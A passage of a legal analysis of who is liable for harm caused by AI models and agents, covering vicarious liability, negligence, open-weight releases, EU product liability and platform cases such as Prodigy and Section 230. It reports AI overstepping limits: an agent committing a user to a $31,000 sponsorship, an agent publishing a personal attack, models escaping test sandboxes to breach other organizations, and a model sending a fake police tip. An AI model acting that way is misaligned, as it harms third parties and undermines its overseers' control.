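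Adding an ordinary negligence claim wouldn't remove this incentive, because the vicarious claim would remain. Ramakrishnan doesn't estimate how strong the incentive would be, and a developer could use both precautions. But identity checks are part of a developer's oversight capacity, since they let it decide who gets access and exclude people later. The employee approach would encourage developers to spend less on these checks and more on training the model.

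Memory raises a similar problem. Suppose a user tells one of a developer's chatbots things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks a different model from the same developer about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model had no record of the first conversation, so its answer is hard to call negligent, and the developer is less likely to be held liable than if one model had handled both conversations. A developer could therefore reduce its liability by keeping its models from sharing warnings.

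Courts would also struggle to decide when a model has been negligent. They might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors, but the comparison stops working once most doctors use the same model. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria that any vicarious liability rule for algorithms should meet and finds that most available versions fail them.

### The agent as a contractor

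Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to a March 2026 New York Times report retold in *Acting with AI*. By the next morning, the agent had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

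Heyneman set the goal and left the means to the agent, much as a customer does with an independent contractor. *Acting with AI* argues that a user in his position shouldn't automatically be liable for those means. The paper compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional legal term for leaving the job to pursue personal business. The user would not be liable for what the agent did in that case.

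Giving an agent more freedom could therefore reduce the user's liability. But a victim can't sue a program as they could a human contractor, so releasing the user would leave the victim with no one to sue unless someone else took the user's place. The paper assigns that role to the developer or deployer. A company that let its agent negotiate and commit money without a spending cap or a request for confirmation might have to pay for the result. If the agent departed entirely from its assigned task, the developer would face strict product liability. Missing records would also count against whoever controlled the logging. Under these rules, a developer would be worse off for leaving its agent unchecked.

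The proposal is less clear about users who deliberately avoid monitoring their agents. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and hadn't read the post before it appeared. In that case, the paper makes the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. A user can therefore be at fault for knowingly granting freedom, yet can also escape liability by setting a loose goal. This oddly encourages users who want protection to give very few instructions.

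Under the Restatement of agency law, a principal is already liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" a human agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He would also allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, based on factors such as access to safety test results and the ability to alter the agent. A developer that could have intervened and chose not to would fare badly under both proposals.

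The weak point of this liability is foreseeability, since the Restatement limits it to harm that was reasonably likely. Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behavior is so hard to predict. A company that never monitored its agent could claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### The risk of treating software as a person

Desai and Riedl think equating AI agents with human agents is a mistake. They warn that the comparison could lead to legal personhood for software, with its own rights and "liability shields". A company could then say that the software caused the harm and should be held liable. They also doubt that legal duties can discipline a program, which doesn't fear fines or lawsuits as a human agent does. They put more trust in technical limits. For example, an AI agent can't buy anything online unless the seller's systems accept the order.

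Their warning applies most to comparisons that treat software as a legal person or a contractor that bears responsibility in the company's place. Lior and Diamantis instead compare software to an employee in order to make someone else pay for what it does, so a court that followed them would expand companies' liability.

Human agents must work with the care that is normal in their field, and those with special skills must use them. Kolt points out that a similar rule for AI, though meant to protect victims, would set a higher standard for an agent built to do taxes than for a general-purpose agent doing the same taxes. Rich developers such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building specialized agents and leave them to companies with less money, whose agents would be less reliable and less safe. This prediction may not hold, because customers' willingness to pay for specialized agents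 could outweigh the added liability. A developer that avoided specialized agents would reduce its liability by promising less, and it could still supervise its agents as closely as before.

### Air Canada and Workday

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline suggested that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The chatbot had wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount, which the airline refused to honor. Air Canada also denied that it was liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". Desai and Riedl report that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's defense in 2024.

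The defense would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person. The chatbot's job was to answer customers' questions, so the airline would probably have been vicariously liable for the chatbot's mistake. But the tribunal handles small claims in one Canadian province, and the case involved a company's own chatbot talking to a customer. The decision gives little guidance on the liability of a developer whose model another company has deployed.

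*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, involves a company in roughly that position. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday, not the employers, under federal discrimination laws that cover employers and their agents.

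According to Chang, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let him argue that the software had a discriminatory effect. She reasoned that the software was taking part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than simply applying employers' criteria "in a rote way." She also found nothing in the discrimination laws that distinguishes delegating work to an automated agent from delegating it to a human one.

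The software's independence weakened Workday's position. Chang contrasts Workday with a company that supplies a database without scoring applicants, which would be providing a mere tool. A vendor worried about this kind of claim would therefore leave more of the decision to the employer's staff. But the legal agent in this case is Workday, so Lin didn't have to decide whether a computer program can be one.

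A vendor like Workday could still argue that it is an independent contractor, because employers can't see or direct how its software ranks people. Chang replies that employers keep enough control to make the vendor their agent, since they can end the contract, turn off features, audit the results or overrule a rejection. This argument is persuasive for the vendor's own liability, because courts require only a little control to find an agency relationship. It is weaker as a reason to make the employer vicariously liable, because a federal appeals court has held that an agent becomes an employee only when the principal has a "much more significant and intrusive right of control".

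In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. Lin let the claims go ahead without deciding whether the software discriminated.

### Break-ins during testing

The lawsuits against Air Canada and Workday arose from tasks the companies had given their software, but in a series of incidents in 2026, AI models did things their developers had not asked for. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and breached other organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four break-ins by its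 Claude models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Each developer was testing its own model, so there was no customer to share the blame. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report in which legal experts said that existing law may fall short. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. If the model is a tool, the company's intention matters, and the company intended to run a test, but if the model is more like an employee, its own aims might count. Ramakrishnan readily accepts that a system that pursues goals has intentions in the relevant sense,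 but he is writing about tort law, and a criminal court might well disagree.

The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. A company whose systems a model damaged could still argue that connecting the test to the internet was negligent. But negligence law might not cover a company whose only loss was the money it spent investigating the intrusion.

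Supervising less could help a developer most when the law requires intent or knowledge. If its staff watched a model break into a stranger's network and let it continue, the developer would have trouble denying that it intended the break-in, but it could easily deny this if nobody was watching. In a negligence case, the lack of monitoring would count against the developer.

Ramakrishnan also expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Anthropic still published its account of the break-ins, which is the kind of document a victim's lawyer would want, so the threat doesn't always prevent disclosure.

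The Trump administration wants AI developers held responsible, and it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

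As Stanciuc reports them, these statements make no exception for models that act on their own, and they don't change what a victim has to prove in court. Bessent's approach relies on existing law to make creators liable, but the experts who spoke to Bloomberg doubted that existing law always does. They were also unsure whether to blame the company that built a model or the business that used it.

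### Whether autonomy helps a defendant

Under current law, an AI agent's autonomy helps a defendant mainly when a claim depends on what somebody intended or on whether the agent was acting for the defendant. The stranger whom the shopping agent defrauded would have trouble proving both, but he would have the same trouble if the developer had supervised the agent carefully. A developer can't count on the same protection by supervising less, because it still has the right and the ability to step in. California has also barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy by itself as a defense.

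Users have a somewhat better chance of avoiding liability, because a court might accept that someone who only set a goal resembles a customer who hires a contractor. That argument comes from a scholarly proposal, not a decided case, and it would shift the cost to the developer or deployer.

Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary vicarious liability can't apply to a developer once other people control its model. A developer therefore has a better chance of avoiding this liability by publishing the weights, which gives up its ability to step in, than by neglecting an agent it hosts.

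## What existing law says about released weights

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A stranger downloads it, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The stranger is liable, but he may be abroad, unidentified or broke. Whether the patient's family can recover damages from the developer depends on which legal rule they sue under, and publishing the weights helps the developer much more under some rules than under others.

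### Vicarious liability

The family's vicarious liability claim would fail because, as Ramakrishnan argues, a model that other people control no longer acts on its developer's behalf. He compares the model to a young man who gets job training from a charity and later commits a wrong while working for someone else, at which point nobody would consider him the charity's agent.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uploads a model without training it to avoid harmful answers, and a user's copy falsely describes an innocent man as a convicted arsonist. Ramakrishnan thinks the man should plausibly have a claim against the developer, but vicarious liability can't provide one, however careless the release was.

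Publishing the weights therefore reduces this kind of legal risk, but perhaps not by much, because courts may never treat a hosted model as a legal agent either.

### Negligence

A developer acts when it uploads a model's weights, and it can do so carelessly. Under American law, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have to take reasonable care. In Ramakrishnan's example, a teenager downloads a model that its developer never tested properly, and the model leads him to harm himself. A negligence claim is available against the developer unless the court makes an exception for policy reasons.

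A developer's inability to fix a model after releasing its weights could count against the developer. If the model encourages suicidal users, the developer can't retrain the downloaded copies or direct those users to mental health services. The developer may not know everything the model can do at release, because users often discover later how to get more out of a model with a little extra training or added software. A jury could reasonably expect more testing before a release that nobody can undo. On his site dri.es, Buytaert, who favors open weights, accepts that publishing a truly dangerous model could permanently end anyone's meaningful control over it.

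AI developers keep some control after they release a model's weights. When someone privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, its security team prepares a fix, publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade. A developer could do the same for released weights, and might be careless if it didn't.

Negligence law also considers a release's benefits. In the earlier example, a court would probably find the university laboratory's release reasonable, and the laboratory would owe nothing, because the benefit to outside researchers far exceeded the expected harm. The developer in the main worked example would have more trouble showing that it acted reasonably, because giving up control added more expected harm than it saved in monitoring costs.

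### Crime, removed safeguards and missing proof

The hospital case is harder than the teenager's because a criminal did the damage. American courts sometimes excuse someone who carelessly makes a crime possible, but they are least likely to do so when the harm is very severe and easy to foresee. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognized that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A program that people mostly use to find and repair flaws is not much like anthrax, so the family's case could go either way.

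The stranger also removed the model's safeguards. Ramakrishnan is much less sure that a developer should pay here, because such claims might make open release unaffordable. The developer would argue that the stranger had turned its model into a different and more dangerous one. The family could reply that every developer knows safeguards are easy to remove. I think the family has the better argument if the model was dangerous without its safeguards, since the developer chose to publish its dangerous abilities too.

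Proof may be the biggest obstacle. The family has to show that the attacker used this particular model, and the developer has no logs from a copy on the attacker's own computer. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier kind of release. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a developer that publishes a risky model without a good reason is more likely to be found careless. Strict liability has no such correction. But even a developer found careless owes no damages if nobody can connect its model to the attack.

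The family must also show that a more careful developer would have prevented the death. Courts often apply this requirement leniently. In a 1962 case, a sailor was found to be missing more than five hours after he was last seen, and the ship's captain chose not to search for him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but an appeals court still ordered the shipowner to pay full damages. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether better treatment would have helped. He concludes that tort law needs to be refined for AI rather than replaced.

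These precedents don't solve the problem of identifying which model caused the harm. The closest help comes from lawsuits over DES, a drug that many companies made. Courts let victims who couldn't identify the maker of their pills recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. That approach would be difficult to apply to released models because, unlike the pills, they differ in what they can do, and people can share copies without anyone counting them.

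Publishing weights therefore gives victims an extra argument that the developer was careless, but makes it harder for them to prove that the developer's model hurt them. I expect the second effect to be larger for harms like cyberattacks, but it may hardly matter in the teenager's case, because his copy of the model is still on his computer.

### American product liability

American courts have begun to treat some software as a product, so product liability may come to cover AI models. A Missouri appeals court did so in 2025 with Lyft's ride-hailing app, as did a federal trial court in Florida with Character Technologies' chatbot. In 2023, a California trial court declined to treat social media platforms as products.

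It is also unclear whether a free download counts as commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer's motive matters. If the developer published the weights with no commercial purpose, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply. But a company may give a model away to sell more of something else, as a business that rents out computers gains customers when good models are free. The Restatement covers companies that provide products to promote another commercial activity, so this kind of release arguably counts as commercial. A university laboratory with no commercial purpose would therefore escape product liability, while the computer rental company might not, although both gave up the same control.

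Courts could extend product liability to every release, but that might make the wrong people liable. Everyone in the chain of distribution is liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who built a free app on the model could have to pay for the developer's mistakes.

The hospital family might lose even against a commercial developer. Some states decide whether a design is defective by what consumers expect from the product. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer maker after someone turned its fertilizer into a weapon, because the victims couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Under that test, it would be hard to call a model defective if it finds software flaws as well as its users expected.

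Hosting a model adds less product liability than one might expect. If a developer's employees overlook signs of misuse, the mistake is in their work, not the model's design, so victims would have to sue for negligence instead.

### The European directive

European law deals with control after sale much more directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if they weren't at fault. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The pre-publication text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), contains recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. Under the recitals, a provider of an AI system is a manufacturer whether the software runs on a customer's device or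 in the cloud.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the stranger whom the shopping agent defrauded couldn't recover anything under it.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If a hacker exploits a weakness in a product, the hacker's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. This rule helps victims of crime more than American law does, but it may not help the hospital family against the weights developer. The attacker exploited a weakness in the hospital's software, not in the model, so that software's maker seems easier to sue.

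Under the directive's definition of "manufacturer's control", a manufacturer has control when it adds components, supplies updates or modifies the product, or when it authorizes or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", even if it never supplies any.

This definition affects an important defense. A manufacturer normally doesn't pay if it can show that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defense if the defect is within its control and comes from:

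- software, including an update
- a digital service connected to the product
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates. But a company that could have supplied a necessary safety update and didn't may have to pay for the resulting damage.

### Whether it pays to give up updates

A company that can no longer update its product keeps the defense for later defects and gets two other advantages, which looks like a reward for giving up control.

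One defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered. Manufacturers generally aren't liable for these, but the defect must have stayed undiscoverable for as long as they controlled the product. Suppose the chatbot developer and the weights developer both launch a model in 2027 with a flaw that nobody can detect until 2029. The chatbot developer still controls its model in 2029, so it can't use this defense for harm that the flaw causes afterwards. The weights developer could use it if it had really lost control in 2027.

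The other advantage is that liability may end sooner. Claims generally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. A developer that keeps changing a hosted model could therefore remain open to claims much longer than one that published a set of weights once.

These advantages are smaller for AI than they appear, because downloaded weights don't change unless someone changes them. If a model encourages a teenager to hurt himself in 2029, it probably already had that defect when the developer uploaded it in 2027, so the defense for later defects wouldn't apply.

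A developer that releases weights may also still have control as the directive defines it. It can't change downloaded copies, but it can publish a corrected version, and a court might call that an ability to supply updates. The developer would then be in the worst legal position if it could fix the model and chose not to. Publishing corrections promptly would serve it best, because the recitals protect a manufacturer whose customer fails to install an update.

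A developer that gives everyone permission to modify its model through an open license has arguably authorized their modifications, which would put them within its control. Read literally, the law could therefore make the developer liable when somebody removes the safeguards. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone connecting a component merely by making the connection possible or failing to forbid it. That weighs somewhat against liability, but an open license expressly permits changes.

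The directive also treats a person as the manufacturer of the new version if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it commercially. The directive doesn't yet apply, so it is still unclear which rule fits an openly licensed model.

### The open-source exclusion

A developer's surest protection is the directive's exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which applies whether or not the developer keeps control of the software. Putting software on a public repository isn't in itself commercial, but charging for it is, and so is collecting users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds the free software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects and the original author isn't.

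The university laboratory would probably qualify, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services probably wouldn't, because supplying something free of charge can still be commercial.

The exclusion could also discourage developers from keeping some legal control. The recitals describe open-source licenses as ones that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. If a noncommercial developer's license bans dangerous uses, it might not meet that description, so dropping the ban could be legally safer. This matters only if the release would otherwise count as supplying a product, and few developers would choose a license for this reason alone.

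### How far EU countries have got

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does this, victims there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but its courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can.

Many EU countries will miss the deadline for writing the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Less than four months before it, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Another twelve had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the fall. Seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Austria later published a draft, but Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*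 on December 4 that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

National laws will still differ slightly once they are all in place. For example, Finland doesn't allow the defense for undiscoverable defects, so a developer that releases weights gains less there by giving up control.

Older products stay under the previous law, from 1985, so a developer that published weights in November 2026 can rely on that law for that release. But a hosted model from the same month would come under the new law once its developer substantially modified it.

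The European Commission proposed a companion to the directive, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates developers but doesn't compensate victims. It can still affect lawsuits, because courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

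As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts developers from both duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information about the model's use under a free and open-source license. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

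The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Open-source AI systems also lose their broader exemption in some cases, such as when they fall into a high-risk category. The Act therefore saves smaller open developers some paperwork, but gives developers of the most powerful models little reason to publish.

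### A proposal to make deployers pay

A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, proposed a much simpler rule. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* responded to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rule would make whoever deploys a model liable for its actions, including criminally, as if they had acted themselves. Google would be responsible for the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own computers, and a private person who ran DeepSeek at home would be responsible for that copy.

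The author argued that companies couldn't avoid the rule by using open-source models, because they would still be deploying them. This is true of companies that use the models, but a developer that only released weights would pay nothing, as in the first row of the worked example.

One reader objected that strict liability would create "an enormous incentive for open weights", especially for the riskiest models. The reader seems to have been replying to a comment that supported Weil's narrower plan, which would apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous uses of advanced AI.

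The author replied that the rule might hurt open models instead. A business could run Kimi and accept the risk, or pay for Claude and let Anthropic accept it, and many businesses would prefer Claude. This is the bargain described earlier, in which a deployer pays a developer to keep control. The objector answered that Anthropic would be crazy to take on unlimited risk and might look for ways to make money from letting others run its models. The author suggested telling judges to keep awards reasonable, and noted that advanced models are difficult to run on a laptop. The objector pointed out that people can easily rent computers, and that the company renting them out wouldn't count as the deployer.

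Another commenter noted that an individual could set up a company just to deploy the model. If that company had no money, victims would have no one to sue who could pay damages.

I think the objection is right about the original proposal, which makes only deployers liable. It is weaker against strict liability for developers that applies equally to hosted and published models, because publishing a model wouldn't remove its developer's liability. Victims would still have trouble proving which model harmed them.

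### The three developers compared

The last column compares publishing weights with hosting the same model.

| Rule | Chatbot developer | Agent developer | Weights developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Possible if courts treat software as an agent | Possible, even if it seldom supervises | Lower: almost certainly none |
| Negligence | Depends on its testing, safeguards and monitoring | Neglected monitoring counts against it | Mixed: the release may be careless, but harm is harder to trace |
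| US product liability | Possible if the model is a product | Possible if the agent is a product | Lower without a commercial motive, otherwise similar |
| EU product liability | Covers defects at launch and many later ones | The same, but not purely financial losses | None if noncommercial and open-source, otherwise somewhat lower for later defects |
| EU AI Act | Full duties for general-purpose models | Full duties for general-purpose models | Fewer duties, except for models with systemic risk |
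| LessWrong proposal | Pays | Pays | Much lower: only those who run the model pay |

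## Court records: online platforms that moderated and platforms that did not

For several months in the mid-1990s, American law came close to basing online services' liability on control alone. A service that ignored what people posted was fairly safe from defamation suits, while one that deleted offensive posts risked liability for every post it missed. Congress changed the rule in 1996. Court records from before and after the change show how judges can arrive at such a rule without meaning to discourage care, and how hard it is to write a better one.

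### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe's subscribers could read newsletters and join more than 150 online forums. CompuServe contracted an outside company to run the journalism forum, and that company contracted with the publisher of a daily newsletter called Rumorville. In 1990 Rumorville called a competitor a "new start-up scam", and the competitor sued CompuServe.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), a federal judge in the Southern District of New York compared CompuServe to a newsstand, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knew or had reason to know the contents. Subscribers could read each issue of the disputed newsletter as soon as its publisher uploaded it, so CompuServe had no chance to review it first. CompuServe won without a trial.

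The competitor also argued that CompuServe was vicariously liable for the forum company's conduct. CompuServe's contract let it remove text that broke its standards, but the judge regarded this as control over the result of the forum company's work, which any customer has over an independent contractor. CompuServe could therefore keep the power to delete text and still avoid liability.

Prodigy, another online service, advertised itself as family-oriented and compared itself to a newspaper. Its software screened posts for offensive language, and it contracted with Board Leaders, who could delete posts that broke its guidelines. After someone wrote on its finance board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired", the firm sued Prodigy for libel.

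In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Judge Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court held that Prodigy was a publisher, and so was liable for a libelous message as if it had written the message itself. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but Ain blamed its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". He also held that the finance board's leader was Prodigy's agent, although his contract said he wasn't, because Prodigy gave him rules to enforce and managed his work. Closer supervision thus exposed Prodigy to a second kind of liability, which CompuServe had avoided by leaving its forum to a contractor.

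Suppose people post 100 defamatory messages on each of two services, and nobody complains. Under the two decisions, a service that never reviews messages is liable for none of them, while one that finds and deletes 90 is liable for the other 10. The Digital Media Law Project's *Immunity for Online Publishers Under the Communications Decency Act* calls this the "perverse upshot" of the rulings.

Ain had considered the objection that his ruling would make networks give up control of their bulletin boards. He answered that the market would pay a network for the extra control and the liability that came with it. In the worked example's terms, he assumed that v, the commercial value of control, would be high enough. That may be true of deleting obscenities, which parents would pay for. It is less likely to be true of deleting libel, because the victim often isn't a customer, and few families would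 pay more to protect a brokerage's reputation.

The two cases differ in more than whether the platform moderated. CompuServe carried a newsletter whose publisher had accepted full responsibility for it, while Prodigy ran an open message board. CompuServe could still have been liable if it had known about the statements and left them up. The New York Supreme Court is a trial court, despite its name. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after Prodigy apologized, according to headlines collected by the Digital Media Law Project, so no appeals court reviewed Ain's decision.

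### The two protections in Section 230

Congress responded within a year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the official report on the bill listed overruling the Prodigy decision among the bill's specific purposes. Representative Chris Cox, who wrote the provision with Ron Wyden, called the decision "backward" because he thought Congress should encourage services to help parents control what their children see.

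Section 230 contains two protections:

- Under (c)(1), the law doesn't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides.
- Under (c)(2), a service isn't liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable".

The two protections cover different lawsuits. Prodigy would rely on the first if a brokerage sued it today over a post it had left up, and could rely on the second, the good-faith clause, if the person who wrote the post sued because Prodigy had deleted it. The good-faith clause wouldn't have protected Prodigy in 1995, even though it looks like the one designed for moderators, because Stratton Oakmont was suing over a post that Prodigy's moderators had missed. Courts have since applied the first protection to removals too, which has made the good-faith clause less important.

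The first federal appeals court to interpret the law read it very broadly. Someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had no connection to the advertisements. Zeran received threats and complained to AOL, which removed the first advertisement, but a similar one soon appeared. He argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like CompuServe, and became liable once it knew about the advertisements.

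The court rejected this argument in 1997, partly because accepting it would discourage moderation. If knowledge created liability, a service that screened its posts would learn about more bad ones and face more claims. Arlen and Kraakman described the same perverse effect that year. The court avoided the problem by protecting services whether or not they know about a post, but this also protects a service that reads a complaint and ignores it.

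### Protection for neglect

Critics of Section 230 say that it protects careless services as well as careful ones. They are right about the first protection, which does not require services to take care. It protects a service that does not moderate even if, as in the worked example, moderation costs $0.5 million a year and would cut the expected harm from $2 million to $0.5 million.

| Rule | Moderating costs the service | Not moderating costs it | It moderates if this brings in more than |
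|---|---|---|---|
| Prodigy and CompuServe | $1m | $0 | $1m |
| Section 230 | $0.5m | $0 | $0.5m |

Section 230 halves the amount of business that moderation must bring in to be worthwhile for a service. But a service that would gain only $0.3 million in business from moderating still won't do it, even though moderation would prevent $1.5 million of harm.

Congress accepted part of this criticism in 2018, when it added an exception to the law for some claims about sex trafficking. A note to the statute, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, in the U.S. Code records Congress's view that websites promoting prostitution had been "reckless" and had "done nothing to prevent the trafficking of children".

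Some courts have also let plaintiffs get around Section 230 by suing over a service's design. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court let the state proceed with a lawsuit over Instagram features that allegedly harm children. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) describes that ruling and a California verdict from the month before, in which a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for allegedly addictive features. A company's design choices are its own conduct, so it can be liable for them without being liable for its users' posts.

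The criticism doesn't justify going back to the earlier rule. Repealing Section 230 without replacing it could revive the distinction between CompuServe and Prodigy, which exposed services to more liability if they moderated. A better rule would have to treat a service that moderates well more favorably than one that does nothing, whereas Section 230's first protection treats them the same.

### The right and ability to control

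Section 230 doesn't cover copyright. Congress created a separate safe harbor for copyright in 1998, in section 512(c) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which, unlike section 230, includes a control test. A website isn't liable for damages when its users upload infringing material if it removes the material once it knows of the infringement or receives a proper notice. But it loses this protection if it has the "right and ability to control" the infringement and profits directly from it.

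Read literally, these words would exclude almost every website from protection, because almost all of them can delete what their users upload. That reading would also make little sense, since a website has to delete infringing material to keep its protection. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, therefore held that control requires "something more" than the ability to remove or block material. It suggested that a website might have such control if it exerts "substantial influence" on what its users do.

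The court's example was a 2002 case against Cybernet, a company that told the websites in its network how to lay out their pages, gave them detailed advice on content and strictly monitored their images. So courts had made it safe to have the power to moderate, but using it thoroughly could still be risky. *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation* (Lemley and Reese, 2004) had already listed the Cybernet decision among those that reduced the safe harbor's benefit.

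*Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017) showed the risk more clearly. LiveJournal hosted a celebrity gossip forum whose moderators reviewed every submission before publication and rejected nearly two-thirds. A photo agency sued over pictures they had approved. The appeals court for the western states sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether this review gave LiveJournal the right and ability to control infringement. The judge also had to decide whether the volunteer moderators were LiveJournal's agents, which depended on how closely the company supervised them. LiveJournal would have faced neither question if the forum had published every submission without review.

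Record companies used a similar argument against Vimeo, a video website whose staff promoted videos they liked, commented on others and removed some that broke its rules. The dispute was over 281 videos that used the companies' music and that Vimeo employees had interacted with.

Vimeo won *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* in the Second Circuit in 2025. The court held that promoting a video doesn't restrict what anyone can post, and that a website may ban pornography or video game recordings to avoid illegality or to appeal to a particular audience. It also relied on how little Vimeo's 74 employees could have done in 2012, when users uploaded about 43,000 videos a day.

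This protects ordinary moderation, partly because ordinary moderation reaches so few posts. The court explained that Congress didn't want to make websites check everything for infringement. But if a website already reviews its users' posts closely for business reasons, also checking them for infringement would add only a modest cost, so Congress was willing to expose it to more liability. That makes some economic sense, but a website can avoid the extra liability by reviewing less.

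In a footnote, the court said it was arguable that only control related to infringement should count. That could make the incentive worse, because a website could screen for pornography without risk, but screening for pirated music might still count against it. The court didn't need to decide this, and its remarks about avoiding illegality suggest that it wouldn't want to punish such screening.

The rule on knowledge also gives websites little reason to train their staff in copyright law. Vimeo's employees had watched the videos, but the court doubted that people without such training would find it obvious that the uses were illegal.

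In September 2025 the Second Circuit refused to reopen the main question. It confirmed two separate ways to prove control. The first, based on strict editorial monitoring, is the only one that can penalize oversight. The second is based on encouraging infringement, as in the Supreme Court's 2005 decision on the file-sharing company Grokster.

Even a rule that protects moderators may be expensive to rely on. The record companies sued Vimeo in December 2009, and Vimeo took 15 years to defeat them with the help of section 512(c), according to law professor Eric Goldman's post *512(c) Helps Vimeo Defeat the Record Labels. It Only Took 15 Years*.

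### Passive help and European law

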